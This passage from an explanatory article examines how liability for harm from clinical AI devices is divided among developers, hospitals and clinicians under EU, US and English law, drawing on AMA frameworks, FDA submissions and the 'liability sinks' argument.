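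For medical devices, these duties take effect on 2 August 2028, along with the Act's other high-risk requirements. They do not give patients a right to compensation, but a patient's lawyer could use a breach as evidence of carelessness, for example if a hospital had assigned an untrained trainee to oversee the software at night.

### What certification does to claims in the United States

American patients can sue a manufacturer over a defective design or a failure to warn, but their chances depend partly on how the FDA authorised the device. Federal law bars states from setting requirements for medical devices that differ from or add to federal ones, and the Supreme Court has applied this to patients' claims. In *Medtronic v Lohr* (1996), it let a patient sue over a pacemaker cleared through the 510(k) route, largely because that route tests whether a device is equivalent to an older one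 and sets few safety requirements. In *Riegel v Medtronic* (2008), it barred claims over a catheter that had premarket approval, except for claims that the manufacturer had broken federal rules.

Premarket approval, the strictest form of certification, gives manufacturers the most protection from lawsuits, so a patient harmed by a device approved this way may be able to sue only the doctor and the hospital. This is still rare for AI, since nearly all authorised AI devices came through 510(k), and their makers can face claims like those over the TruDi system. Courts have said less about devices authorised through the De Novo route.

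The "learned intermediary" doctrine, which most states accept, also tends to move responsibility towards the doctor. Under it, a manufacturer can meet its duty to warn by warning the physician instead of the patient. If the instructions for the bleed software say that it misses small bleeds, a radiologist who ignores them weakens her own legal defense and strengthens the manufacturer's.

A contract can also protect a developer from liability. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes an Alabama case in which a patient died after screening with a software tool for heart abnormalities. The developer was not liable because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. That decision does not settle the matter elsewhere. Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that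 companies that design, train and deploy AI systems are responsible for what those systems do.

Patients may also struggle to prove their case. Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School, quoted in Medical Brief, expects it to be difficult to get information about how a product works, propose a reasonable alternative design and show that the AI caused the poor outcome. The hospital, doctor and developer may blame one another, and their contracts may already have shifted the cost from one to another.

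The federal government has added a duty that falls directly on clinicians. A rule described in the American Medical Association's (AMA) *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* requires physicians and hospitals to make "reasonable efforts" to identify discrimination by clinical algorithms and reduce the resulting harm. The AMA, the country's largest physicians' group, supported a ban on such discrimination but strongly opposed creating new liability for physicians. A doctor in a small practice, who has no access to the training data, could reasonably be unsure what efforts the rule requires.

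### British law and professional guidance

The new EU directive does not apply in England, where patients can bring strict liability claims under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. It is uncertain whether the Act covers software supplied on its own, rather than as part of a machine. A patient whose bleed went unnoticed may therefore find it simpler to sue the hospital trust for negligence.

Even if the trust pays, the radiologist may have to answer to the General Medical Council (GMC), which registers and disciplines British doctors. The GMC says that its professional standards apply in the same way when doctors use AI, and that doctors remain responsible for the decisions they take with it. Its core guidance, *Good medical practice* (2024), also tells doctors to work within the limits of their competence and to report safety incidents involving medical devices, including software.

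A radiologist could breach this guidance by using software she doesn't understand well enough to use safely, even if no patient came to harm. A patient might also win compensation from the hospital trust for poor training or a badly chosen threshold without any finding against the radiologist. The guidance doesn't specify how thoroughly she must check a device that her hospital has validated, and it doesn't make her responsible for the device's design.

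### How the AMA would divide responsibility

In a survey published in March by the AMA (2026), liability frameworks ranked highest among the regulatory actions that American physicians considered essential for building trust in AI tools and increasing their use. The AMA campaigns on this issue, and its announcement gives no percentage for this result. A liability rule may make doctors more willing to rely on AI, but it doesn't by itself make a device more accurate. Doctors' trust would be no better calibrated unless the rule also led developers or hospitals to improve and monitor their devices.

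In October 2026 the AMA published an issue brief that gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities. Its central argument is that physicians should not have to stand between clinical AI and patient harm when they do not control much of the development and deployment, as *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports. The brief also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, according to *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026). Under such a clause, a customer agrees to cover the vendor's costs if a patient sues, so a hospital could have to pay for a defect it had no way to find.

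A separate AMA framework from the same month covers agentic AI, systems that carry out clinical functions with some independence. According to Kallur's *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework*, it assigns accountability based on each participant's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. The framework is not binding, but its criteria can also be applied to simpler devices.

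Suppose the bleed software misses a small bleed in a patient who has just had brain surgery. If the developer knew about this weakness and told no one, it had the knowledge to prevent the harm and could have done so with a warning. If the developer warned the hospital but the hospital never told its staff, most of the responsibility moves to the hospital. If the radiologist had read the warning and had enough time, but still skimmed the scan because the software hadn't flagged it, she could most easily have prevented the harm. Often all three will have contributed, and the criteria do not show how to divide responsibility among them.

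The AMA's governing body went further on 9 November. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* reports that the association will seek laws to protect physicians who choose not to use an AI tool or not to follow its recommendation. When a defective product harms a patient, the policy places liability on the vendor, manufacturer or distributor. Bettelheim adds that the AMA wants protection for physicians who use a tool as intended, compulsory liability insurance for AI companies, and liability for hospitals and insurers when a product they required doctors to use causes harm.

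Legal protection for clinicians who override a device would remove much of the pressure to agree with it, but could leave some patients without compensation. If the software correctly flags a bleed and a radiologist carelessly dismisses the flag, the patient cannot blame the developer, whose product worked. If the law also shielded the radiologist, the patient might have no one to claim from. A narrower law could avoid this by providing that an override is not in itself evidence of negligence, while still letting the patient prove that the reading was careless.

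The AMA also wants physicians to stay in charge. In June it adopted a policy that AI should assist physicians under their oversight and never make decisions autonomously. A framework it published with the Digital Medicine Society makes physicians ultimately responsible for decisions that reflect patients' goals, according to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*. A critic could object that doctors are asking for authority without liability. Their position is consistent if doctors answer for their own judgement and developers answer for defects, but the more firmly doctors insist on making the final decision, the easier it is for a developer to argue that the doctor's decision caused the harm.

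### Hospitals and device makers before the FDA

Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that healthcare provider groups asked the FDA in October to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The request followed an FDA proposal on regulating them, and the groups argued that the companies are best equipped to evaluate the devices. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally also want developers and vendors to monitor performance, because the "black box" nature of many systems makes flaws hard to identify.

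AdvaMed, which represents device makers, instead urges the FDA to keep its current approaches for generative AI devices and avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. This argument is reasonable for, say, a program that measures a known cyst, where a mistake would rarely do much harm, but weaker for software that might miss a bleed, where a mistake can be fatal and may go unreported.

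The providers' argument also has a limit, because developers need hospitals' diagnoses to monitor a device. The FDA could require a developer to collect performance data and improve labelling. But it does not decide malpractice claims, so a doctor could still face a lawsuit over a device whose maker had met every FDA requirement.

### Clinicians as "liability sinks"

Lawton, Morgan, Porter and colleagues (2024) fear that clinicians will be held liable for faults in AI systems they don't control. In *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, they criticise the usual arrangement, in which the AI makes a recommendation and the clinician accepts or rejects it. The clinician may do little more than quickly check the AI's answer before a decision is made, yet she is still legally responsible for it. She then absorbs liability as a heat sink absorbs heat from a computer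 chip, without enough understanding of the recommendation or practical control over it.

English law gives some support to this fear. A patient can bring an ordinary negligence claim over the clinician's decision, while a claim against the developer may begin with a dispute over whether software is a product. A clinician or hospital that loses can seek a contribution from the developer, but must bring and prove that claim. The Alabama licence shows how a developer can use the clinician's final say in its own defence.

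It is less certain whether clinicians will bear much of the *financial* liability. In the NHS the trust normally pays, and in the EU the new directive gives patients a more direct way to claim compensation from the manufacturer. Too few cases have been decided to show who has paid so far. But a trust's insurance does not spare a radiologist the investigation, the GMC's questions or the knowledge that a patient was harmed. Lawton and colleagues also worry about this emotional toll on clinicians.

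Moving all liability to developers might lead radiologists to check less carefully, because they would have nothing to lose legally. Lawton and colleagues instead argue for redesigning the work so that AI supports the conversation between clinician and patient rather than giving the clinician a recommendation to approve. The bleed software, for example, could show the radiologist the suspicious area and the estimated probability and leave the conclusion to her. She would then have more control over the decision for which the law holds her responsible, provided that the hospital gave her enough time to make it.
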